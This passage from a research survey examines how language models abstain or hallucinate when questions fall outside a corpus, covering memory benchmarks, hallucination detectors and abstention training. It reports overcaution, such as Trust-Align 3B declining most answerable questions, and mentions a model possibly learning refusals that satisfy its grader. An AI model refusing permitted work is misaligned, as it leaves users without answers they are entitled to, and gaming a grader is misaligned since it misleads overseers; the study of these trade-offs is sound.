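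The scoring was also generous. The judge accepted flat denials such as "No, I have not performed it", and even a reply that an AI has no personal experiences. Where the posts don't settle the matter, such a denial is a premise denial, not an admission of ignorance. GPT-6 Luna graded refusals both in training and in the final test, so MusicTwins may partly have learned to produce refusals that Luna accepts. But MusicTwins doesn't seem to have become reluctant to answer in general. Its score on 100 questions about the person's background, all answerable from the posts, fell only from 89.1 to 88.4.

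### Remembering a user

For an assistant with a memory, the corpus is its past conversations with the user, and anything the user never brought up is outside it. The standard test, LoCoMo (2024), has ten conversations of about 600 turns each, and 446 of its 1,986 questions can't be answered from the conversation.

Many published scores leave these 446 questions out. *MemForest* (2026) notes that the public test code for two memory systems, Mem0 and EverMemOS, skips them. *MemoryTax* (2026), which tests models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5, follows Mem0 in skipping them. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) excludes them from its main score because the usual scoring awards a point for answering that no information is available, so a system that has lost half the conversation gains points as a result.

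That is a good reason to average the two kinds of question separately, but it doesn't justify dropping the unanswerable ones. MemForest reports them separately, and *REMem* (2026) includes them as essential for judging whether a system can refuse.

The most useful 2026 result comes from *Route to Remember*, which tested one model, Qwen3.5 9B, with the LoCoMo conversations in two forms. In one, training stored the conversations in a small set of added parameters. In the other, the model received text extracted from the conversations. This is close to comparing a corpus-tuned model with a corpus-grounded system on the same personal corpus. The two forms scored about the same overall, at 46.9% and 46.4%, and both failed on the unanswerable questions. Adding a step that verified the answer and generated it again made far more difference than where the memories were kept, raising the score on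 those questions to 73.1% and the overall score to 60.4%.

Other scoring schemes would give different numbers for the same replies. *Temporal Order Matters for Agentic Memory* (2026) grades LoCoMo answers from 0 to 3. On an unanswerable question, a reply earns 0 for presenting the tempting wrong answer as true, 1 for expressing uncertainty without clearly rejecting the premise, 2 for recognising that the information may not be available, and 3 for stating clearly that it isn't in the conversation. A hesitant but honest reply therefore loses marks, which seems harsh for a system whose search may have missed something.

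Better memory doesn't necessarily make a system more likely to admit that it doesn't know something. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compared several memory systems and found that 93.9% of the most accurate system's errors were specific wrong answers rather than abstentions, against 62.7% for the least accurate. If, hypothetically, the most accurate system failed on 10 questions in 100 and the least accurate on 50, they would give about 9 and 31 wrong answers respectively. The most accurate system would mislead its user less often, but when it failed, it would rarely warn them by abstaining.

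LongMemEval, the other common benchmark, tests abstention as one of five abilities. The version in *Drawing on Memory* (2026) places the evidence among 4,575 real chat sessions and asks 100 questions, 20 of them about things the user never mentioned. It scores those 20 separately, but each is worth five percentage points, so a ten-point gap between two systems could reflect a difference of only two questions.

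The instructions matter here too. *CALM* (2026) uses a prompt for LongMemEval that warns that some questions may have no answer in the memories and adds, "Do not guess personal details or infer unsupported facts." Xie and colleagues found that models with search were more likely to abstain when given such a warning. A model's score with this kind of prompt is therefore probably better than its performance would be in a product without one.

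Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AI YOU Town*, give a hint of what a model falls back on when its memory is empty, which none of these scores shows. They built a digital twin with a memory of past conversations and tested it on 300 LoCoMo questions, with partial credit for partly correct answers. Without any memory, GPT-5.4's average score fell from 0.628 to 0.417. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to answers based on the question alone or on general expectations. Such answers still earned two-thirds of the original score, so a plausible guess about someone's life can do quite well on a lenient test. By contrast, when their own system builds a profile of its user, it is instructed to leave a field empty if there isn't enough evidence for it.

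A model may also answer a question about someone missing from its records with details about someone else. *MemFail* (2026) tests for this by storing an essay about one person and asking about another who doesn't appear in it. The model should say it has no information or ask who is meant, and any answer that uses the first person's details counts as wrong. This mistake would be easy to make with family papers, since a question about one brother will bring up letters about the other.

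### Answering from the user's own documents

A tool such as Google's NotebookLM has the clearest boundary, because its corpus is whatever the user has uploaded. The persona experiments apply to it only partly. A document tool is supposed to report anything in the documents, whoever knew it at the time, so Tang and colleagues' result for a search of the whole novel is less worrying here. Renze's test with excerpts is closer to how such a tool is used, since GPT-5.4 had a real person's records and permission to admit ignorance. However, it had to produce an anecdote for every day, which makes a model much more likely to invent things than answering a question does.

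Do Rosario and colleagues' canary questions are closer still, but they concerned public facts. A researcher could avoid this by removing two months of entries from an unpublished diary before uploading it. The researcher would then know the answers to questions about the missing months, but the model could not look them up. Asking the same questions with the complete diary uploaded would show whether the tool could find those answers when they were there. The test should also include details the diarist never recorded, like the brother's birthday, since the rest of the diary would give the model plenty of material for a convincing guess.

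## Is a narrow model's ignorance easier for others to detect?

When a model invents an answer, a person or another program may still catch it. Readers can do this unaided if they know the truth. Anyone today can see that Ranke-4B's description of Adolf Hitler as a philosopher born in 1860 is false. But nobody now knows what the merchant paid for indigo in a month whose letters are lost, so a reader can't check an invented price against the real one. A narrow model would be safer to use if its corpus offered some other way to detect inventions.

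Detectors are programs that look for such answers. Some search the corpus, some measure how closely the question resembles it, and others read the model's confidence or internal activity. Most studies score each detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Looking for support in the corpus

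*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes an assistant that answers from a research group's own papers and runs on the group's computers. The part that reads papers abstains unless it finds a supporting sentence. After each reply, a separate program checks the cited references and attaches a warning if it can't verify one.

The researchers took questions the system had answered correctly, removed the source paper for each, and asked again. The system abstained on about nine in ten of these questions with two Qwen models, and on about eight in ten with GPT-OSS 20B. They also tried 300 references to papers that don't exist, and compared every identifier in the replies with the list of papers in the collection. The system never presented an invented paper as one of the group's own. This check needs no human or model judge, because a closed collection has a complete list of its contents.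 But it only confirms that a cited paper is in the collection, and the paper may not support the claim.

Fischer and colleagues point out that removing a paper tests abstention only if the system has no internet access, because otherwise it could find the paper elsewhere. It could also have learned the paper's contents in pretraining. The base model answered 38.7% of 199 literature questions correctly without any search. So an answer may be right even if a corpus search shows that the collection doesn't support it. We can conclude that a model had no way to learn a fact missing from the corpus only if it was trained on that corpus alone, without leakage.

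Nor does a search of this kind require a small corpus. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, worked with OLMo-2, a family of general models whose developers published all 4 trillion tokens of training text. An index finds any phrase in this text within milliseconds. Before the model answers, a program counts how often the names in the question occur, and searches Wikipedia if the average is below 1,000. It then extracts the claims from each sentence the model writes and counts:

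co-occurrence = number of stretches of 1,000 tokens in the corpus that contain both names in the claim

If the count is zero, the program searches Wikipedia and has the model rewrite the sentence. In one example, the model wrongly named Mario Camerini as a film's director with high confidence, but the corpus never mentioned him and the film together. On two sets of questions that require several facts, the method's accuracy was 5 to 12 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method.

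The method also worked with models whose training text is secret, using the OLMo-2 corpus as a stand-in, and gained up to 14 points with Qwen2.5 32B. The owner of an archive can therefore check more reliably than the user of a closed commercial model, mainly because the owner has the text and much less because the text is narrow.

Min and colleagues warn that finding two names together doesn't prove the claim about them. This weakness is serious for the merchant's letters because "indigo" and "four shillings" probably appear together in several of them. An invented price of four shillings for a lost month would then pass the test.

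### Judging whether the passages are enough

A language model can judge whether passages contain enough information to answer a question, not just whether words occur together. Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro their definition of sufficient context and one worked example, then had it label whether each question's passages were sufficient. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 cases. With so few cases, the true figure could be about five points higher or lower, but the cases were deliberately hard, and many passages mentioned a name from the question without answering it. Checking whether the passages contained the correct answer's words matched the human labels only 81% of the time, and that method can't be used on real users' questions because the correct answer is unknown.

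A system could abstain whenever the rater finds the passages insufficient, but it would lose the many questions that models get right anyway. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the rater's label with the model's confidence. For commercial models, they asked for the two likeliest answers and the probability of each. For open models, they sampled 20 answers and had the model judge several times whether each was correct. They then fitted a standard formula, logistic regression, to past answers:

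probability of hallucination = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence + c × label))

Here the label is 1 for sufficient passages and 0 for insufficient ones, and the fitting procedure picks a, b and c. The system abstains when the probability is above a threshold, which its owner can set according to how much a wrong answer matters.

At the same share of questions answered, adding the label to confidence improved accuracy most for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA, by more than 10% when the model answered only its safest questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 5% on the same dataset when it answered about 70% of the questions. For Gemma on Musique, the label had no weight in the fitted formula. These experiments used FLAMe, a smaller, cheaper rater that was right on 88% of the 115 cases, so a more accurate rater might have helped more.

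The rater reads only what the search returns, so "insufficient" may just mean that the search missed the right letter. With a small archive, a program could show the rater everything. FLAMe already splits long texts into chunks of 1,600 tokens and rates the whole text sufficient if any chunk is. But an archive of five million words would make about 4,000 chunks. If the rater wrongly accepted one chunk in a thousand, it would accept about four for each unanswerable question, and any one of them would make the whole archive count as sufficient. It would also miss answers that depend on two letters in different chunks.

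### Distance from the corpus

Measuring distance takes much less computation, because the detector needs only the question. It compares the question's embedding, the same list of numbers that a search uses, with the embeddings of texts or questions known to belong to the corpus.

Shankar, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare*, built a detector for when a system that answers from obstetrics and gynaecology guidelines should abstain. They had ChatGPT write questions from the guidelines and selected 100,000 of them. They then trained a small neural network to give each question a number, its "energy", that is low if the question belongs to the guidelines and high if it doesn't. The system abstains when the energy is high.

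The tests used two kinds of outside question. The easy ones came from a general medical exam and from SQuAD, whose questions are about Wikipedia articles. For the near-misses, a model rewrote guideline questions to belong to another specialty, for example by changing the uterus to the prostate. On the easy questions, measuring the distance to the nearest known questions worked almost perfectly, with a ranking score above 0.998. On the near-misses, that method scored 0.855, compared with 0.961 for the energy model and about 0.95 for an ordinary classifier.

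These good scores depended on the training examples. Without near-misses in training, one of the detectors scored only 0.58 on them, not far above guessing. With near-misses but no easy examples, scores on easy questions fell below 0.80. In their abstract, Shankar and colleagues describe the choice of examples as not essential for the hard cases, which seems inconsistent with these figures. The same rewriting procedure also produced the near-misses in both training and test, so the 0.961 score would probably be lower on questions from real patients.

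A question about indigo in a month whose letters are lost is even closer to the corpus, because it differs from an answerable question only in its date. Checking that date against a list of the months with surviving letters would identify the question as unanswerable more reliably than any measure of its distance from the corpus.

Questions from real users are a harder test than generated ones. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025) fitted distance detectors separately to collections in 16 domains, including one from a chatbot about COVID-19 vaccines. On clean test data, where the outside questions came from the other domains, the best detector labelled 99% of questions correctly. The researchers also hand-labelled 201 questions from 4chan users who had attacked the chatbot, some of which were abusive but answerable. On these questions, the best detector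 was right 77% of the time, and several others tied at exactly 76.6%, which may mean that they rejected everything.

Prompting GPT-4o to judge each question worked better than the distance detector, but took about three seconds per question, compared with about 26 millionths of a second for the detector. In a test with 150 outside questions and 150 inside ones, GPT-4o caught 89 of the outside questions and wrongly rejected 24 of the inside ones. The distance detector caught 48 and wrongly rejected 16. Some of the outside questions may have been answerable, because they came from the unlabelled 4chan set.

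Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also had people grade the system's answers on a five-point scale. Answers to questions outside the corpus were less relevant than answers to questions inside it (4.37 on average, against 4.71), but did not differ significantly in correctness (4.38 against 4.43). GPT-4o wrote the answers, and its training data presumably included a good deal about vaccines. A distance detector finds questions outside the corpus, but a general model may still answer many of them correctly.

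### A model that knows one dataset

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) ran an early test of a narrowly trained model's confidence. They trained BERT, a small language model of the time, on the SQuAD dataset to pick the answer to a question out of a passage. They tested it on a mixture of questions, half from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets, such as trivia with web snippets or questions about news stories. It answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly and between 18% and 48% of the others.

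The model's confidence was lower on unfamiliar questions, but not by enough to reflect its lower accuracy. Of the answers it gave with a probability of 0.6, about 80% were right if the question came from SQuAD and 45% if it came from elsewhere. A user who learned how far to trust the model from familiar questions would trust it too much on unfamiliar ones.

Kamath and her co-authors then trained a second program, a calibrator, to predict whether each answer was right from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 questions from SQuAD and 1,600 from another outside dataset, which was never the one used in the test. The table gives the share of questions each method could answer while keeping 80% of its answers correct.

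| Method of deciding when to answer | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 48.2% |
| Model's own confidence, after extra training on outside questions | 51.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and outside questions | 56.1% |
| Perfect knowledge of which answers are right | 74.9% |

The calibrator probably works partly by recognising which dataset a passage comes from, since typical passage lengths differ between datasets and leaving out passage length cut the last calibrator's figure to 51.7%. Someone with an archive could still copy the method easily, because the outside questions don't have to be the ones users will later ask.

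The calibrator nearly failed on SQuAD 2.0's look-alike questions, which the passages don't answer. Using its confidence to decide which questions were unanswerable scored 54.0%, against 48.9% for treating every question alike. Kamath and colleagues conclude that spotting unanswerable questions is a very different task from knowing when to abstain on unfamiliar material. BERT is far weaker than current models, so the exact percentages no longer matter much, but the near-misses in the healthcare study caused trouble for the same reason.

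### Are a better model's mistakes harder to find?

Historical models' surprisal rises past their cutoff, and Zucchet and colleagues' tiny model was less confident about people outside its corpus, so a detector has signals to use in a corpus-only model. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024), Hron, Culp and colleagues tested how well detectors work on such models as the models grow. They trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch on facts from a database. Each fact had three parts, such as an album, the relation "has track" and a track name. Given the first two parts, a model had to supply the third, and any answer that wasn't in the database counted as a hallucination.

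Each fact appeared only once in the data, so the models needed at least 20 passes to learn the facts well. On the smallest dataset, the largest and longest-trained model still made errors on about 5% of the facts it had read. Every model was wrong at least half the time on facts it had not read, and long training eventually made these errors more common.

The researchers then trained a separate detector for each model. The best kind was a copy of the model, trained further to judge whether a complete statement was a hallucination. Detectors scored lower for larger models, even though the researchers knew exactly what was in each model's training data, which Schulman had thought would be key to making detectors work.

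The result is weaker than it looks, because of how they measured detection. Their score combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, with recall, the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. Hron and colleagues state that this score does not depend on how often the model hallucinates, but it does. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones:

| Model's error rate | Wrong answers flagged, per 1,000 answers | Right answers flagged | Precision |
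|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 5% | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |

The detector is equally good in both rows, but its precision halves when the model makes fewer mistakes. Larger models did make fewer mistakes, so some, perhaps most, of the fall in the detectors' scores would have happened even if those mistakes were no harder to recognise. Either way, a larger share of the warnings users get about a better model will be false alarms.

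The detectors also dealt only with facts that the models had been trained on but failed to reproduce. An invented price for a month whose records are lost is a different kind of error, and it might be easier to detect if the model is less confident about it.

### Signals inside the model

Some general models have an internal signal for unfamiliar names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for it in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many simpler features. They sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs into known and unknown, according to whether the model could state facts about them. One feature was active almost only on known names, and another almost only on unknown ones. The unknown-name feature responds to "20 Angry Men" but not to the real film, *12 Angry Men*. It was also active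 more often on the titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

These features affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused to answer almost every question, even about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

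A detector could read such features before the model writes anything. But the features concern names, and a model that has learned an archive will recognize most names in a question about it. Corpus-tuned models may also lose these features. Shen and colleagues found that tuning Llama 3 8B on a few contracts erased a similar internal distinction between familiar facts and invented things.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied why a model that has a signal of this kind may answer anyway. They tested ten general models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions with no known answer, on SQuAD 2.0, and on questions from which they had removed a necessary document. Just before the model writes its first token, they calculated:

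margin = score of the likeliest token that begins an answer − score of the likeliest token that begins an abstention

A positive margin means the model leans toward answering, and the margin's sign matched what the model did next in 97.6% of cases. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average ranking score of 0.811, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. The lowest ranking score, 0.640, was on SQuAD 2.0, where unanswerable questions are written to look like answerable ones.

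To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and other main processing block. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while pushing all the gates first open and then closed. The parts whose gates resisted this pressure made up the circuit, typically about 5% of the total. Parts that favor answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that favor abstaining, which are often too weak to reverse the decision. Strengthening the parts that favor abstaining reduced unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%.

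Reading the circuit worked better than adjusting it. A small network trained on the activity of the circuit's parts reached a ranking score of 0.864 and cut needless abstentions to 12.7%. Without retraining, it was also about seven points more accurate than the models' own margins on two new sets of questions. An outside program can therefore detect a good deal of ignorance that a model's answers don't reveal. But the experiment tested only general models, so it doesn't show whether narrowness makes the signal clearer.

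Users of commercial models can't read the models' internal activity, so they have to work from the output. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) combines three measures, each between 0 and 1: how often three answers to the same question agree (A), how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded (P), and what share of the answer's words appear in the supplied text (C).

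lack of support = 1 − (A + P + C) ÷ 3

The gate blocks any answer that scores above 0.55. In a small test with older OpenAI models, it let through the answers to all ten answerable questions, but also 70% of the answers to questions on which two sources disagreed. The models consistently followed one of the sources. With values of 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, roughly the lowest in these cases, the score is 0.54, just low enough to pass. An invented sentence about the merchant would probably pass too, because it would share much of its vocabulary with his letters.

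### Moving a detector to another corpus

Training a detector takes many questions with known outcomes, so the owner of a small archive may prefer to borrow one trained on other material. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained detectors that use a small set of a model's neurons, one for each of six subjects in each of five models, and tested every detector on every subject. *TriLens* (2026) introduces a detector that uses the model's uncertainty at each layer. It makes similar comparisons between four question sets for this detector and two earlier methods, ICR Probe and SAPLMA. The table gives average ranking scores.

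| Detector | Same subject or question set | A different one |
|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons, in Vaddi and Vaddi | 0.783 | 0.563 |
| SAPLMA | 0.778 | 0.678 |
| ICR Probe | 0.825 | 0.738 |
| TriLens | 0.907 | 0.848 |

The neuron detectors were almost useless on a new subject. But the six subjects also involved very different tasks, including trivia, judging the tone of financial news and finding security flaws in computer code, and any wrong answer counted as a hallucination. A detector that works on one set of letters should have a better chance of working on another.

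Other results are mixed. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that none of the detectors it tested beat guessing on new data, while *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) reports that a method designed to transfer between datasets did so well for many pairs. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), detectors trained on one collection of retrieval errors scored 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering in another collection, but only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries, even though the first collection included summaries. The question-answering result is encouraging for people who want to question an archive.

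An owner who replaces the general model in a system may also need a new detector. In *CHORD* (2026), detectors that read one model's internal activity became nearly random when applied to another model's. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), the detector stayed attached to its original model, which read text that other models had written, and the ranking score fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. This second arrangement would suit an archive, because the owner could keep one open model as a permanent checker.

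The threshold for flagging an answer as a likely hallucination is harder to carry over to new questions. *HalluScan* (2026) found a hallucination rate of 93% on scientific questions and 2.5% on commonsense ones. Thresholds set where hallucinations were common worked well on similar material, but on the commonsense questions they scored close to zero on a measure that combines precision and recall. A model built on an archive of letters could have the same trouble if its users changed from editors who know the letters and ask mostly answerable questions to novelists looking for local color, who ask many questions the letters can't answer.

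A bounded corpus makes it unusually easy to train a new detector. Removing some letters and putting them back, as in the test with an unpublished diary, gives matched examples of unanswerable and answerable questions without hand labelling. These would be near-misses, the kind of example the healthcare detectors needed. This works for a corpus-grounded system if the general model has never read the letters. For a corpus-only or corpus-tuned model, the owner would have to train a second copy without them. Fischer and colleagues removed papers this way only to test their assistant, so it is still unknown how useful such examples are for training a detector.

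## General models and training to abstain

Anyone who builds a tool on an archive today starts from a general model. Its developer has already trained it, deliberately or not, to guess or to decline when it doesn't know the answer. Developers differ greatly in this. By one measure, the most cautious leading model of autumn 2026 guesses less than a tenth as often as the least cautious.

### How often leading models guess

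The measure is the AA-Omniscience guess share, which is the proportion of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. The test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics at launch, when Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to get a difficult question wrong than right. For version 1.1, released in October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones.

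Most models score lower on the new version because it is harder. Models don't seem to have memorised the questions that are now public. Artificial Analysis found that the net scores of 86 models on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

The table's figures for the Gemini models and the guess share of Claude Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The figures for GPT-6.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong.

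| Model and effort setting | Guess share | Correct, of all | Wrong, of all | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | 48% | 2% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | 58% | 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 50% | 65% | 17% | 48 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, max | 55% | – | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 59% | Second highest | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 69% | 68% | 22% | 46 |

Some of these numbers follow from the others. If g is the guess share:

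accuracy = (net score ÷ 100 + g) ÷ (1 + g)

For Claude Opus 5.5 this gives (0.48 + 0.50) ÷ 1.50, or 65%, which is consistent with the firm's 66% at the next setting down. Working backwards from the formula puts the guess share for Claude Fable 5.1 between 65% and 73%, a range caused by rounding. Only Claude Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, answers more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra.

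Opus 5.5 and Argon get almost the same net score, but out of 100 questions, Opus gets about 17 more right than Argon and about 15 more wrong. A quiz player would prefer Opus, but a historian who can't check the answers might well prefer Argon, because it gives 24 right answers for each wrong one, compared with about 4 for Opus.

The two Gemini models suggest that a developer doesn't have to choose between knowledge and caution. Carbon gets 10 more questions in 100 right than Argon and only two or three more wrong. The results for OpenAI's recent models are mixed. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guess share fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Later that month, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reported that the guess share fell from 60% to 54% between two versions of the cheaper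 Sol model, while accuracy rose by 8 points. But on version 1.1 of the test, the guess share rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra is far lower. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the launch post first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% within hours. A 2% rate and a 50% guess share can both be accurate, because the guess share excludes every question the model gets right and the test consists of hard questions. The guess share matters more when choosing a model for an archive, because the model will fail questions the archive can't answer unless it abstains.

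Developers also have a new reason to discourage guessing. This test makes up 15% of the overall index that Artificial Analysis uses to rank models, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding wrong guesses. Accuracy still counts for more, but nine of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

### Size and age are poor guides

Abstention should fall as models grow if small models are better at recognising their limits, as OpenAI's Māori example suggests, but it should rise if recognising a strange question takes broad knowledge. Thakur and colleagues looked for such trends in DeclineCraft, using results with one search. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings of the same models and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed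 if the two measures are unrelated.

| Measures compared | Models | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters, correct abstention | 20 | −0.24 | 0.31 |
| Active parameters, correct abstention | 20 | +0.21 | 0.37 |
| Release month, correct abstention | 27 | −0.16 | 0.42 |
| Total parameters, marks on answerable questions | 20 | +0.60 | 0.005 |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, a small part of the total in many recent models. Larger models clearly knew more, or read the passages better, but they didn't reliably abstain more or less often than smaller ones. This test is weak because, with only 20 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant, so it could have missed a moderate trend in either direction.

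The result for release date also changes if premise denials count as abstentions, presumably because recent families such as Qwen3.5 deny premises so often. Across all 40 configurations, those that scored higher on answerable questions tended to abstain slightly less on unanswerable ones, but this correlation (−0.28) was not quite significant.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) similarly found that scaling models up did little to help them abstain. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, missing details and outdated answers. Extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Developers have since replaced most of those models, but DeclineCraft's results for newer ones show no sign that scaling has solved the problem.

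Comparing models within a family removes some of the differences between developers. In DeclineCraft, the 4-billion- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models abstained about equally often, but the 8-billion-parameter model abstained much less. In a September list from Artificial Analysis, the guess share was 12% for the 3-billion-parameter version of G9v3 and 13% for a version that, judging by its name, has 39 billion. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much to use as Astra, so it is probably smaller, and it guesses slightly less.

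MiniCPM5-1B ranked first on the same September list, with a guess share of 1%. In a sense, this supports the idea that a small model can recognize its limits. But a model with a billion parameters can't hold many obscure facts, so it must have declined most of the test, and a model that declines by default would get the same guess share as one that assesses whether it can answer each question.

None of these comparisons tests narrowness directly. A small general model has been trained on text about nearly everything but retains less of it than a large one. TypewriterLM is larger than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 but was trained on nothing written after 1913. Results on size are therefore only partly relevant to the half-knowledge argument. A small general model probably has more half-knowledge than a large one, but a corpus-only model has none about large parts of the world.

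### How developers train a model to abstain

The early methods changed the answers in the training set. *R-Tuning* (2024) tests a model on the training questions, then fine-tunes it to add that it is sure on the questions it got right and unsure on the others. The method resembles Gekhman and colleagues' relabelling of unknown facts and has the same drawback for an archive, where nearly every fact would get the "unsure" label.

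Later methods deal with models that read retrieved passages, which avoids this problem because the model no longer has to remember the archive. One of them is Trust-Align, which Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, describe as a large set of preference data combined with direct preference optimisation. Each training example in this kind of training has a prompt and two replies, one better than the other. The model's parameters change so as to increase:

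margin = ln(new ÷ old probability of the better reply) − ln(new ÷ old probability of the worse reply)

For the merchant's letters, the prompt might contain three letters about indigo and ask for its price in a month that none of them covers. It would be paired with two replies, a better one that declines to answer and a worse one that invents a price. Training on this pair makes the refusal more likely relative to the invented price. A weakness of this method is that somebody has to produce a great many pairs.

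GRACE, the method Zhao and colleagues propose, builds its unanswerable examples automatically. It starts with questions for which people have already marked the supporting passage and the key sentences in it. Several search programs each retrieve passages for every question, and the researchers split the results at random into two halves. In one half, if the search missed the supporting passage, they put it in place of the lowest-ranked result. In the other half, they replace the supporting passage with a distracting one.

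This is the same method as removing letters from an archive and putting them back. Zhao and colleagues also explain why a cruder version would fail. If the answerable examples contained only the right passage and the unanswerable ones only random text, a model could tell them apart by subject alone. It would then learn nothing about the harder case of passages about indigo from the wrong month.

The model then trains by reinforcement learning, with points awarded in stages:

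- A reply in the wrong format gets 0, and training ignores the rest of it.
- A reply in the right format gets 0.5.
- A correct judgement on whether the passages are sufficient adds 1.
- If the passages are sufficient and the model has judged so, it gets further points according to how closely its quoted evidence and its answer match the reference.

The scoring implies a threshold, which we can work out. Let p be the chance that the passages are sufficient, and c the points a model can expect for its evidence and answer. Treating the passages as sufficient earns 0.5 + p(1 + c) on average, and calling them insufficient earns 0.5 + (1 − p). The first is larger when:

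p > 1 ÷ (2 + c)

If a perfect answer adds one point, a model that would probably answer correctly from sufficient passages should answer whenever it estimates more than a 33% chance that the passages are sufficient. GRACE's scoring therefore favors answering, even though GRACE trains models to abstain. An archive owner who wanted a 75% threshold could raise the reward for correctly calling the passages insufficient from 1 point to 6.

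GRACE also does not quite train models to abstain. After warning that the evidence is insufficient, the model may still offer an answer from its parametric knowledge, though that answer receives no reward in training. This suits general questions, where the model may well know the answer. Asked about a price in a private archive, however, the model would give the warning and then an invented price, and people who quote the price may leave out the warning.

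Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions from HotpotQA and from QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. They report that 2,000 annotated examples were enough for Qwen3 4B to beat much larger models in overall accuracy, which counts both right answers and correct refusals. An archivist could plausibly mark the supporting passages for 2,000 questions, though it would take weeks.

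### What trained caution costs

Thakur and colleagues compared three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain with the base models they were built on. All three abstained on more of the unanswerable questions than their base models did, but also attempted fewer of the answerable ones. The correct abstention rate was 35.7% for Qwen2.5 3B and 89.3% for Trust-Align 3B, the version tuned from it. But Trust-Align 3B attempted only 43.6% of the questions that the wiki answers, compared with an average of 97.3% for the 40 ordinary configurations.

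Trust-Align 3B declined 56.4% of the answerable questions, and failed searches explain only a small part of this. The search returned the source passage for 91.0% of the answerable questions, so a model that declined only when that passage was missing would have declined 9% of them. Other models correctly answered some of the questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, using the same passages.

With Trust-Align, the model gets about 57% on the benchmark's balanced F1 score, which is worse than the 67% for a model that answers everything. That score treats the two kinds of failure as equally bad, and an archive's owner may not agree. Suppose that 10 of every 100 questions to the archive have no answer in it, and that the base model attempts 97% of the rest, like the average configuration. Trust-Align would cut unsupported replies to those 10 questions from about 6 to 1, but it would also cut attempts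 at the other 90 from 87 to 39. Few owners would accept losing 48 attempts to avoid 5 unsupported replies, even though some of the lost attempts would have been wrong. If half the questions had no answer, the owner would lose about one attempt for each unsupported reply avoided.

Thakur and colleagues say the three tuned models move along a frontier rather than beyond it. The frontier is the highest correct abstention rate that any ordinary configuration reaches without attempting fewer answerable questions. On this evidence, tuning mostly made the models more reluctant to answer, and did not make them much better at telling which questions to decline. A strict prompt has a similar effect and requires no training.

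A model can be more cautious without losing this much. Gemma 4 31B, which was not specially tuned to abstain, reached 83.3% with one search and thinking switched off. It has the advantage of being about ten times the size of Trust-Align 3B, but its result suggests that ordinary training by a large developer can produce nearly as much abstention. In Becker and colleagues' experiment with biographies, the share of supported claims rose but their number fell by half, a loss similar to Trust-Align's.

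### Does the habit carry over to another corpus?

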